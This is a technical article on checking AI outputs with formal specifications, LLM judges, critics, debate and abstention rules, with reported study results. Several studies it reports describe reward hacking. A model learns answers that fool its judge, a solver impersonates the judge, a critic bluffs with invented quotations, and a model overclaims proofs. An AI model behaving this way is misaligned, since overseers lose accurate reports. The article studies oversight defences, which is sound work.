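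The complete set of formulas then goes through up to six rounds of repair. One round checks for formulas that are weaker than the text because of missing rules, dropped conditions or loosened thresholds. Another checks for formulas that are too strict. For example, a trial might recruit patients who currently have a blood clot but exclude anyone who had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) in the past three years. Taken literally, the exclusion would rule out patients because of the clot that qualifies them, so the repaired formula counts only earlier episodes.

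SatIR found 3.25 suitable trials per patient for the patient's main complaint, compared with 2.17 for the best rival system. A language model labelled trials as suitable or not, and of the 27 labels that two clinicians reviewed, one accepted 25 and the other 24. Zhou, Jin and colleagues prove that their search finds every trial that matches according to the formulas, but the formulas can be wrong. They examined 57 clear cases in which a rival had found a suitable trial that SatIR missed, and 27 came from mistakes in translating the patient's record or the trial's rules. The extra checks also require many model calls for each trial, and the model that compares meanings can make the same mistakes as any other judge.

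A model fails to translate some requirements however often it tries. SatIR then weakens or skips the requirement and records that it has done so. This is sensible in a search, where the worst outcome is to miss a suitable trial and a model later reads the original text of each match. For an overseer that accepts or rejects outputs, the worst outcome is to accept a bad output, and every skipped requirement makes that more likely. The overseer should send the requirement to a judge or withhold its approval.

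*KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. Its verdict records whether a result is verified outright, verified on the condition that certain named assumptions hold, found to have a problem, or left unfinished, with a reason. One agent writes each formal statement and another reviews it. The system compares the statement with the paper before proving it, and afterwards uses a digital fingerprint to detect any change. In three published papers that later needed corrections, KAPPA found the known error each time. When the same language model worked with Lean directly, it reported some results as proved after proving only narrower versions of them. Three papers are a small sample, and checking a paper this way can take hours.

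### When the output and its checker share a mistake

All these checks become weaker if the same model does the task, writes the formula and writes the test cases. Suppose the travel agent misreads "on arrival day" as "no earlier than arrival day" and books a hotel from 18 March. If the same model writes the formula, it may write "check-in ≥ arrival", and the solver will confirm that the booking complies. If the model also writes the test cases, it may label a late check-in as acceptable, and the formula will pass its tests too.

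Chen and colleagues describe a critical failure mode of their system, in which a model's answer and its checker are both wrong but agree. When the checker rejects an answer, the model tries again. This usually improves the answers, but it can replace a right answer with a wrong one that a faulty checker accepts.

Having a second model write the formula helps only where its misreadings of the requirement differ from the agent's. Even models from different developers share some errors, as they do when they vote as judges. Yin (2026) therefore argues in *Grading the Graders* that another language model's answer is external to the system under test but not independent of it.

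Showing the formula to the agent adds to the risk. In one of FormalJudge's experiments, agents received the Dafny code and an explanation of what they had violated, then tried again. The safety benchmark score of Claude Opus 4.5, which also wrote the specifications, rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. A separate model gave the final verdicts, which offers some protection. But an agent that can read "check-in ≥ arrival" can satisfy it with any later date, and its score would improve if the verdict were based on the same formula.

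Evidence from outside the models is the best protection against a misread requirement. Before booking anything, the travel agent could show the user three sample trips, with the hotel stay starting the day before arrival in one, on the day of arrival in another and the day after in the third, and ask which are acceptable. The user could answer in a few seconds, and the answers would expose the misreading even if every model involved had made it.

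## Making the judge answer first, and giving it a critic

Some requirements can't be checked by code or a solver, so a judge has to check them. If neither PubMed nor the trial registry establishes how study C assigned its patients, a judge has to read the study's report, usually without a correct answer to compare its verdict with. A developer may also use such verdicts as the reward in training, which gives a model thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept.

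### Training against a judge with no answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what this does to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training worked as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each problem.
2. The same model, now acting as the judge, accepts or rejects each answer. It sees the problem and the answer but no answer key.
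3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones and less likely to write answers like the rejected ones.
4. The process repeats with the updated model.

Zhou had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. Zhou made the model answer with almost no reasoning so that it would get most problems wrong and leave plenty of errors to study. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed between 20% and 21%.

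This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. The judge's verdicts seem to have caused it, because when Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

After training, the model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were more convincing. Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the model's wrong answers to 128 of the problems, from before and after training. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

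When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, served as both answerer and judge, hacking occurred in three of five runs.

### How the two error rates produce the gap

As with the hospital's tables, the expected pass rate is (1 − r)θ + a(1 − θ), where a and r are the false accept and false reject rates. Subtracting θ, the true share of right answers, gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

gap = a(1 − θ) − rθ.

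Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and right answers that it rejects narrow it. Before training, θ was 0.209, a was 0.651 and r was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.651 × 0.791 − 0.036 × 0.209, meaning the judge already overstated accuracy by about 51 percentage points. Training added about 23 more, almost entirely by raising the false accept rate.

Since a cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − θ. The gap can be as large as 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time. This limit follows from the definitions, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments do show how close to the limit training can bring a judge. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual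 questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge slightly understated the model's accuracy.

So the 94% pass rate with 20% accuracy comes from a setting designed to produce many errors. A much stronger model could be in the same position on problems it mostly gets wrong.

### Why three judges did not rescue each other

An obvious remedy is to add judges from other developers and accept an answer only if every judge accepts it. Zhou tried this on the same answers, without further training.

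| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and that they largely agree on what looks plausible. Training then makes wrong answers look better to all of them. Changing the voting rule does not solve this, because an answer that every judge is almost certain to accept will almost certainly pass under either a majority or a unanimous rule. The panel needs a member that rejects answers for a reason unrelated to how they look.

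The table supports part of this. Llama and Gemma played no role in the training, yet both accepted more wrong answers afterwards, so what the model learned was not specific to the Qwen judge. But if the three judges had erred independently at these rates, they would still have jointly accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Their tendency to accept the same ones adds only eight points. The larger problem is that each judge accepts so many wrong answers on its own.

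Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false accept rate from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that had no part in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before this training and 85% after.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself did not help much. Zhou's ordinary prompt already told it to do this, and a stricter prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. With the stricter prompt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training.

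Zhou then made the judge write its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false accept rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer throughout. This test had only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one mistake. In a larger test, the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the model's answers, and its false accept rate was 1.0% to 1.2%.

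The judge in the larger test wrongly rejected about 3% of right answers, compared with nearly 4% when it simply scored the answers it was shown. The remedy therefore removed almost all the false accepts without adding false rejects, unlike the strict prompts that earlier experiments tried on scientific claims.

It works because a wrong answer can now pass only if the judge makes the same mistake independently. If s is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly by itself, then

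false accept rate ≤ 1 − s.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so its false accept rate should have been at most 7%. With the stricter prompt, the rate was more than 70%, which means the judge was influenced by the answer it was shown, an effect known as anchoring, instead of relying on an independent solution. A team can test its own judge the same way by having it solve a sample of tasks alone and comparing its error rate on those tasks with its false accept rate.

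The judge that solved problems without seeing the model's answers accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the training reward. This prevented the hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward did not teach it more mathematics.

The experiment made the judge's job unusually easy, because the judge was far better at the task than the model it was judging. Both were the same model, but it solved 93% of the problems as the judge and only about 21% when it had to answer without reasoning. An overseer of a stronger model would be worse at the task than the model it was judging. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved the problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the judge that scored answers, so extra room to reason may explain part of the improvement.

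In Zhou's programming experiment, a judge chose the best of 16 programs, and Zhou compared the share of chosen programs that the judge passed with the share that passed hidden tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. All the models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the near-perfect results come from problems with a single number as the answer.

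### Plausible answers and relevant ones

Plausibility includes relevance but goes beyond it. A wrong answer to a school mathematics problem is normally still about that problem, so a judge that checked only the topic would have accepted nearly all the wrong answers. Zhou's untrained judge rejected 35% of them, so it was responding to more than the topic. It seems to have accepted answers for looking right, which is not quite association-based verification.

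In the doctor's table, the row for study C is relevant, but anyone who reads its last column can see that the patients' own doctors prescribed the drug. A model trained against a judge that reads this column might learn to write "Assigned patients by lot" there instead. The table would be just as relevant and more plausible, but it would still contain an observational study.

The doctor's task also has many right answers. If ten suitable trials exist, there are 120 ways to choose three. A judge that made its own table first and accepted only an exact match would reject almost every good table. When GPT-4 wrote its own answer before judging the LLMBar pairs, it used that answer as a guide and did not require a match.

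For the doctor's table, the judge could commit to answers to smaller questions that each have only one answer. It could read the report of study C and write down how the patients came to receive the drug before looking at the table. Zhou did not test this. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or to tests that a program can run.

A rubric alone does not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two faults that appear when a model trains against a rubric. The judge may accept that a response meets requirements when stronger judges say it does not. Or the rubric may omit something important, so that even strong judges using it prefer responses that judges without a rubric consider worse overall. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues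 (2026) found that neither larger judges nor added rubrics prevented reward hacking on open-ended tasks. They also found that training against judges that reason before scoring produced outputs that deceived other judges too.

### When the judge overrules the reference

If a trusted reference answer exists, the judge should only need to compare the answer being judged with it, not solve the task. But a judge may trust its own knowledge over the reference, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference*.

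The questions came from four existing datasets, and each reference answer was replaced with a wrong one. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, the answer was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judge had to decide whether a response agreed with the reference it was given, whether or not the reference was true. Half of the responses matched the altered reference and half gave the original answer, so a judge could score 50% by rejecting everything.

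On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the altered ones. Across the judges, the drop was especially large on responses that matched the altered reference, which the judges often rejected. Accuracy hardly fell when the altered reference agreed with what the judge believed, so the judges could do the comparison but failed when the reference contradicted their beliefs.

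Larger models within a family were not consistently better, but models that reason before answering did well. Qwen-3-30B fell by 49 points on the science questions, compared with 14 for its reasoning version. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on those questions and at most 2.8 on any of the four datasets. Telling GPT-4o more explicitly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

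A judge's refusal to accept a false answer is defensible, but real references are often newer than the judge. Suppose the registry has just corrected its entry for study C from "randomised" to "nonrandomised", and the judge remembers the old entry. If it had to answer before seeing the registry, it might stick with "randomised" afterwards. Neither Zhou nor Lee and colleagues tested that combination, but GPT-4o's result with step-by-step reasoning gives some reason for concern. Where a reliable record exists, a program should make the comparison if it can. Committing first is more useful when no such record exists and the judge is good at the task.

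### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A judge that cannot solve a task may still be able to check a specific objection to an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by giving a strong model two roles. As the proposer, it wrote an answer and argued for it. As the critic, it said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge then accepted or rejected the answer. The comparison condition, called consultancy, kept the proposer but had no critic.

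The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids. The fourth column of the table gives the change in F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. The last column comes from a review of transcripts and covers only cases where the judge reached the right verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Right verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without → with a critic |
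|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, lowering the judge's false accept rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points while its false reject rate stayed about the same. But the size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the first pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, mainly because the judge's performance without a critic improved.

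Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the last two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain why both conditions held.

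*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain account of the same experiments, describes a programming task about building a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the task and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

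Another critic also correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that listed n = 0 as a special case the program handled, but the program contained no such case. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Its table looked like a check, but it had not compared the objection with the code.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and that first critique reached the same verdict as it did after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The judge can probably work out what to check from one specific objection, and more argument adds little once it has checked. On the programming tasks, a second model that defended its own answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

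A useful critique of the doctor's table would be that the patients in study C got the drug from their own doctors, so the study was not randomised. A judge can check that against one cell. But a critic might also complain that study A is small. That complaint is on topic, but the doctor set no minimum size, so a judge that accepted it without checking the specification would wrongly reject the table.

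Tests of a critic, like tests of a judge, should therefore check its reasons as well as its verdicts. For such tests, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with errors that experts had identified. One part consists of arguments with the right verdict on a program but a wrong explanation of its flaw.

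### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on the judge's verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which Elasky and colleagues did not do. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

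In the debate version, one model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, even if it was right.

Without a critic, the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver learned to use authoritative language and insert comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

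| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not drop later in training, because a team with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

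The critic helped, but it did not become honest. Some versions of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for winning, so it learned to concede only rarely. It found real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When its critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

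Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations, and the judge was easily persuaded. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable and improved accuracy, but it made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no reward for bluffing, which may be one reason their judges gained nothing more from later rounds.

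It is not known whether debate training would work as well on problems that, unlike mathematics problems, have no definite answers. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why it kept the judge reliable here. Debate training was also slower, partly because only half of each training batch went to improving the solver.

### People who research the answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking things up protects human overseers against convincing mistakes. In the study, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, saw GPT-4's answer and gave new probabilities. They then did about 20 minutes of online research before giving their final probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy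 was 75%.

After their research, people in the control group were right 74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. A second group, which also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, was right 73% of the time. Experts later reviewed the questions for the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of those questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

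Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". If GPT-4 is usually right, finding nothing against its answer is some reason to trust it, but not a strong one for someone who doesn't know the field well enough to recognise a contradiction. The annotators for RuVerBench followed a stricter rule and had to find positive evidence that an output met each requirement.

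Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people using a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, the conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 5.6, and people did best when they asked nothing, so the improvement probably didn't come from questioning the chatbot and catching its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them, which helps only while people know things that the model does not.

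Showing people both sides may help somewhat. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The model alone scored 75%. The extended study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports a clearer benefit. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately after a debate than after one-sided advice. The two studies used different questions and comparisons, so their results do not directly conflict.

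The freelancers gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, so in a sense they had answered first. This did not protect them, probably because their first estimates were close to even odds and gave them little reason to doubt a confident answer. Zhou's smallest programming judge had a similar problem because its own solutions were mostly wrong. A reviewer of the doctor's table is in a better position if the question is how the patients in study C came to receive the drug, because the reviewer should find the answer stated directly in the study's report.

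## Combining checks, abstaining and counting the coverage lost

A program can look up how each study in the doctor's table assigned its patients, but some studies have no usable record. A judge can read the reports of those studies, and a person can look at any the judge can't settle. An overseer built this way needs a rule for when a check gives no answer. Its error rates also mean little unless its builder reports how many outputs it left undecided.

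### Pass, fail or unknown

Every check, including the judge, should be able to return pass, fail or unknown, as the program for the doctor's table does. If a check returns unknown, the requirement goes to the next check, or to a person if no check remains. A check that can return only pass or fail has to mark a missing record as one or the other, and nobody can later separate those cases from the ones it settled.

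A builder also has to limit when a check may return unknown, or a model could avoid a fail by leaving out the thing to be checked. Under Bhardwaj and colleagues' rule, a check must return fail when something the model was responsible for producing is missing or malformed. It may return unknown only for problems outside the model's control, such as an unreadable reference file.

This explains why a blank cell in the doctor's table fails, while a genuine record that doesn't give the study's design counts as unknown. It also means a PubMed identifier that matches no record should fail, because the model supplied it. Unreadable cells are harder to judge, because the program may be at fault, as it was with the comma in "1,180". The builder should fix such faults before applying the strict rule.

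If every check must pass, their order affects only the amount of work, so the check that takes the least work should run first. For example, if a table fails a check because it has four rows, a judge doesn't need to read the three reports. If a later check runs only when an earlier one returns unknown, the order also affects the verdict. The most accurate check should then go first, because the first check to return an answer decides the verdict.

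Rechecking settled cases can lower accuracy. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model recheck its own answers and change any that failed. On a set of common-sense questions, rechecking everything lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. On school mathematics problems, rechecking everything left accuracy at 93.4%, while rechecking only the 3% of answers picked out by a small classifier raised it to 94.5%. Letting the model write a longer first attempt worked equally well and took less computation.

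### The hospital's tables with two checks

The hospital's judge accepts 40% of violating tables and 95% of compliant ones. Suppose the 200 bad tables among the hospital's 1,000 all break the type requirement, and the hospital adds a program that looks up each study's design. The program finds the records it needs for 70% of the tables. Of those, it accepts 1% of the violating tables and rejects 4% of the compliant ones. These rates are invented too.

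If records are missing equally often for violating and compliant tables, the program decides 140 violating and 560 compliant tables. It accepts 1.4 of the violating ones on average (1% of 140) and 537.6 of the compliant ones (96% of 560). If the judge decides the remaining 60 violating and 240 compliant tables, it accepts 24 of the violating ones (40%) and 228 of the compliant ones (95%).

| | Judge alone | Program, then judge | Program, then review |
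|---|---|---|---|
| Violating tables accepted | 80 | 25.4 | 1.4 |
| Compliant tables accepted | 760 | 765.6 | 537.6 |
| Compliant tables rejected | 40 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| Tables sent to a person | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Share of accepted tables that violate | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Verdict coverage | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The 3.2% is 25.4 ÷ 791, and the 0.3% is 1.4 ÷ 539. The 0.3% excludes anything the reviewers later accept. If they are no better than the judge, the hospital's rate returns to 3.2%.

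In the design without review, 24 of the 25.4 bad tables come from the 300 that the judge decided, so having the judge also confirm every table that the program passed would achieve little. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a judge that can only veto what code has passed cannot increase false accepts, however easily a model can fool it. Such a judge can still reject good tables. If its errors were independent of the program's, it would remove 0.8 more bad tables and 27 more good ones, and the share of bad tables would stay at 3.2%.

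Records are probably not missing equally often. PubMed tags most randomised trials as such but tags few cohort studies as observational, so the lookup will return unknown more often for tables with a study like C. If 120 of the 300 undecided tables are violating, instead of 60, the program decides 80 violating and 620 compliant tables.

- If the judge takes the rest, the hospital accepts 0.8 + 48 = 48.8 violating and 595.2 + 171 = 766.2 compliant tables, so 6.0% of the accepted tables are bad, nearly twice as many as before.
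- If people take the rest, only 0.8 of the 596 tables accepted by the program are bad, or 0.1%.

With review, the published figures would look better, since verdict coverage is still 70% and the share of bad tables has fallen from 0.3% to 0.1%. But the program now settles only 40% of the violating tables, and 40% of the tables sent to reviewers are bad. Reporting verdict coverage separately for violating and compliant outputs would show this.

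### The curve of coverage against error

Many judges give a confidence with each verdict, so the builder can choose how sure a judge must be before its verdict counts. For a threshold t,

coverage(t) = outputs with confidence of at least t ÷ all outputs

error(t) = wrong verdicts among those outputs ÷ outputs with confidence of at least t.

Plotting error against coverage for every threshold t gives the risk–coverage curve. Error falls steeply as the judge abstains more if its confidence is a good predictor of whether it is right. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat and abstaining only loses coverage. Gemma's curve in the search experiments would have been nearly flat for passages it accepted, because it was as confident when wrong as when right.

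*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) summarises a curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average error over all levels of coverage. A check with no adjustable threshold gives only one point on the curve. The hospital's program is at 70% coverage and 3.4% error, since 23.8 of its 700 verdicts are wrong. But nearly all of those errors are false rejects, so for anyone worried about bad tables, the share of accepted outputs that violate the requirement is a better quantity to plot.

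Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoAgent*, measured three points on such a curve. Their system makes infographics from supplied evidence and checks each one against a list of requirements, for instance that a figure matches its source or that an arrow points to the right part of a chart. These are the results for the checks that rely on a model:

| Thresholds | Coverage | Error among decided cases |
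|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 97.0% | 14.5% |
| Default | 94.2% | 9.8% |
| Conservative | 85.0% | 6.2% |

Going from default to conservative turns 92 verdicts in every 1,000 into unknowns and removes about 40 errors, so more than half of those verdicts were right. Going from relaxed to default turns only 28 verdicts into unknowns but removes about 48 errors. Abstaining on 28 verdicts can remove at most 28 errors, so the default thresholds must also have corrected some verdicts, unless the figures contain a mistake.

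Abstention varied by type of check. Li and colleagues audited 600 decisions. The last column below excludes the unknowns.

| What the check tests | Decisions | Unknown | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text, values and layout, read by code | 240 | 0% | 96.3 |
| Whether the evidence supports a claim | 150 | 5.3% | 88.1 |
| Whether labels and arrows refer to the right object | 110 | 2.7% | 84.9 |
| Whether the picture shows what it should | 100 | 10.0% | 82.7 |

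The checks on labels and arrows abstained about half as often as the evidence checks but were less accurate, so a low abstention rate is not a sign of reliability.

The system certified an infographic only if it passed every critical requirement, so an "unknown" result on any of them prevented certification. A separate evaluator then judged all 200 test infographics using a checklist the system had not seen.

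| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Met every critical requirement | 106 | 17 |
| Broke a critical requirement | 9 | 68 |

The system certified 9 of the 77 bad infographics, a false accept rate of 11.7%. Of the certified infographics, 7.8% were bad, compared with 38.5% of all of them. The system withheld certification from 17 of the good ones, or 13.8%. The second column combines fails and unknowns, so we can't tell how many of those 17 the checks wrongly failed and how many they couldn't settle.

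Certification also covered only the critical requirements. Of the 200 infographics, 57 passed the complete evaluation, so at least 58 of the 115 certified ones had some fault. The evaluator came from the same family of models as the checks, so if both missed the same fault, the infographic would count as a true pass.

### Outputs that pass several checks

Another way to reduce false accepts is to check the same requirement several times and accept only outputs that pass every time. Let p be the share of outputs that are compliant and a the false accept rate, and suppose that the checks never reject a compliant output. If their errors are independent, a violating output passes k checks with probability aᵏ, so the share of compliant outputs among those that pass is

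p ÷ (p + (1 − p)aᵏ).

With p at 50% and a at 30%, five independent checks would make 99.8% of accepted outputs good. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when some violations are harder to catch than others. Each violation then has its own probability of being accepted, and the average of the kth powers of those probabilities replaces aᵏ. In Han's example, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same violation, five checks give 95.3%. The other 4.7% of accepted outputs are bad, about twenty times the share that the independent calculation predicts.

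The difference can be large for a judge like the hospital's, which has a false accept rate of 40%. The table shows how many of 200 violating tables the judge still accepts after repeated runs, under three assumptions about which ones it misses.

| Runs that must all accept | Every table has a 40% chance | A quarter always pass, the rest have a 20% chance | The 80 on-topic violations always pass, the other 120 never do |
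|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 56 | 80 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 80 |

All three judges look the same after one run. Later runs help less because the remaining violations are the ones the judge tends to miss. If a share s of violations always passes, no number of runs can raise the compliant share of accepted outputs above p ÷ (p + (1 − p)s). For the middle judge, that limit is 0.8 ÷ 0.85, or 94%. The last column shows the judge that checks only the subject, and repeating its check doesn't improve the result. A registry lookup could improve it because the lookup doesn't depend on what the table appears to be about.

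Two verdicts on each violating output are enough to estimate the correlation. If b is the share that the judge accepts both times,

correlation = (b − a²) ÷ (a(1 − a)).

For the three judges, b is 0.16, 0.28 and 0.40, so the correlation is 0, 0.5 and 1. Han recommends adding more runs when the correlation is low and a different kind of check when it is high. The violations should be the system's own mistakes, because a judge may catch other mistakes more easily. Two verdicts are not enough to find the limit. In Han's simulations, it took about fifty runs to separate violations that always passed from ones that passed 97% of the time. After five runs, the two looked almost the same.

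Extra checks can do harm when they also reject good outputs. In another of Han's examples, half the outputs are good, and a check accepts 67% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones on average. The share of good outputs among those that pass rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. Some bad outputs pass almost every time, while few good ones do, so those bad outputs make up a growing share of what is left.

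Han's figures come from a model and simulated data, not real judges. But Han cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Random checks from a complete list

When a specification is too long to check in full, a reviewer can check a random sample of its requirements. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks this takes when the reviewer makes mistakes.

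Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, and the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A random check then exposes the fault with probability 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.009, and the schedule survives n checks with probability

(1 − 0.009)ⁿ.

The chance that all n checks miss the fault falls to 5% only when n reaches 332. An organiser with time for just 20 checks would catch the fault about 17% of the time. The "95% assurance" from 332 passed checks means that a schedule with a conflict would get through at most 5% of the time, not that the schedule is 95% likely to be free of conflicts.

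So many checks are needed mostly because the list is long and the same items are drawn repeatedly. Even perfect execution would require 299 checks. Going through the whole list once takes 100 checks and catches the fault 90% of the time. Going through it twice takes 200 checks and catches the fault 99% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Random draws make more sense when a bad output probably breaks many requirements. If ten of the 100 were broken, 32 checks would be enough.

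The guarantee requires a complete list, and the model must not be able to change the list or the records. The organiser may also follow up anything suspicious, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. If half the checks are follow-ups, the total number of checks needed roughly doubles.

Long reviews also reject more good outputs. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound schedule below 5% over 332 checks with independent errors, the organiser would need a false-reject rate of no more than about one in 6,500 checks. The doctor's specification has only six requirements, so the hospital should check them all.

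### Guaranteed agreement at a stated coverage

A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose a threshold that accounts for this. Its judges compare two responses and predict which one people would prefer.

1. People label a few hundred comparisons, called the calibration set.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
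3. A program starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement with people, given how few cases it has seen.
4. It stops before that limit exceeds the target.

Strict targets require many calibration cases because the upper limit on the error rate has to meet them. To support a claim that its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, a judge needs at least 59 decided calibration cases, even if it makes no errors.

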